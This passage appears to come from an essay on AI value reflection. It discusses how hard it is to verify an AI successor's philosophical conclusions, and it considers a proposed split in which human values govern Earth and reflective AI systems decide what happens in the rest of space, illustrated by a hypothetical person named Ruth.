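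It is also hard to check whether the successor has reflected well. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, but also says that philosophers haven't agreed on the questions that matter most. They could therefore judge the successor's arguments but would have no agreed answers to check its conclusions against. A never-worse test would not help, because the successor would be working from values that Ruth never held.

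The post proposes a deal for people who fear they won't like the results, in which present human values would govern the Earth and its surroundings and reflective AI systems would decide what happens in the rest of space. Ruth's successor could offer her a small version of this by keeping her scans as they are and running the copy on a distant machine she will never see. The scans would then be as good as the baseline, so *g* would be 0, and the strict test would still reject the offer if running the copy could be bad at all. The distance helps only if Ruth doesn't mind what happens to a copy she never meets, and she has no view on that yet.
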